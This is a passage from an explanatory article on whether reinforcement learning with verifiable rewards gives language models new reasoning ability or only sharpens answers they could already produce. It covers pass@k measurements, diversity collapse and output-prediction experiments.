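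Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that such losses can hide real gains. Some problems that a 7B base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. The losses came from continued training on problems the model could already solve. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average accuracy on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard tests.

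*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem that would reconcile the two sides. The base model must eventually overtake the trained model if training lowers the success rate on the hardest problems the base model can solve, but otherwise it need not. Whether a particular training run does this has to be measured.

Neither side's measure shows where a new solution came from. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so a problem counted as unsolvable can be one the model solves rarely. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that training of this kind makes no progress if the base model can never produce a correct answer. But a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and no finite number of failures can show that the probability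 is zero.

High pass@k has the opposite weakness. It shows that a correct answer is among the attempts, but not that the model can identify it. Picking one answer out of 256 can take up to 8 bits of information, which came from the answer key or the tests in Yue and colleagues' measurements. A base model that "can solve" a problem in this sense may still need a very good judge to pick out the correct answer.

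True rewards also differ from votes even if they only sharpen the model's existing answers. In the earlier example of ten questions, training on the majority stopped at 70% accuracy because the most common answer was wrong on three of them. An interpreter or answer key would reward the right answer on all ten, so training could in principle reach 100% using only answers the model had already produced.

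Pass@k is useless for a judge that says only "correct" or "incorrect", because a coin flip would give the right verdict at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Predicting a program's output is a better test because there are many possible answers. On one set of model-written programs, the released version of CWM predicted 57.7% of outputs correctly on the first attempt and 80.4% within five. After Maimon and colleagues trained it on both solving and prediction, the figures were 80.2% and 87.2%. Sharpening could account for nearly all of the first-attempt gain, because the released model could already reach that level within five attempts. The smaller gain within five attempts might be new ability, or the released model might have reached the same score with more attempts.
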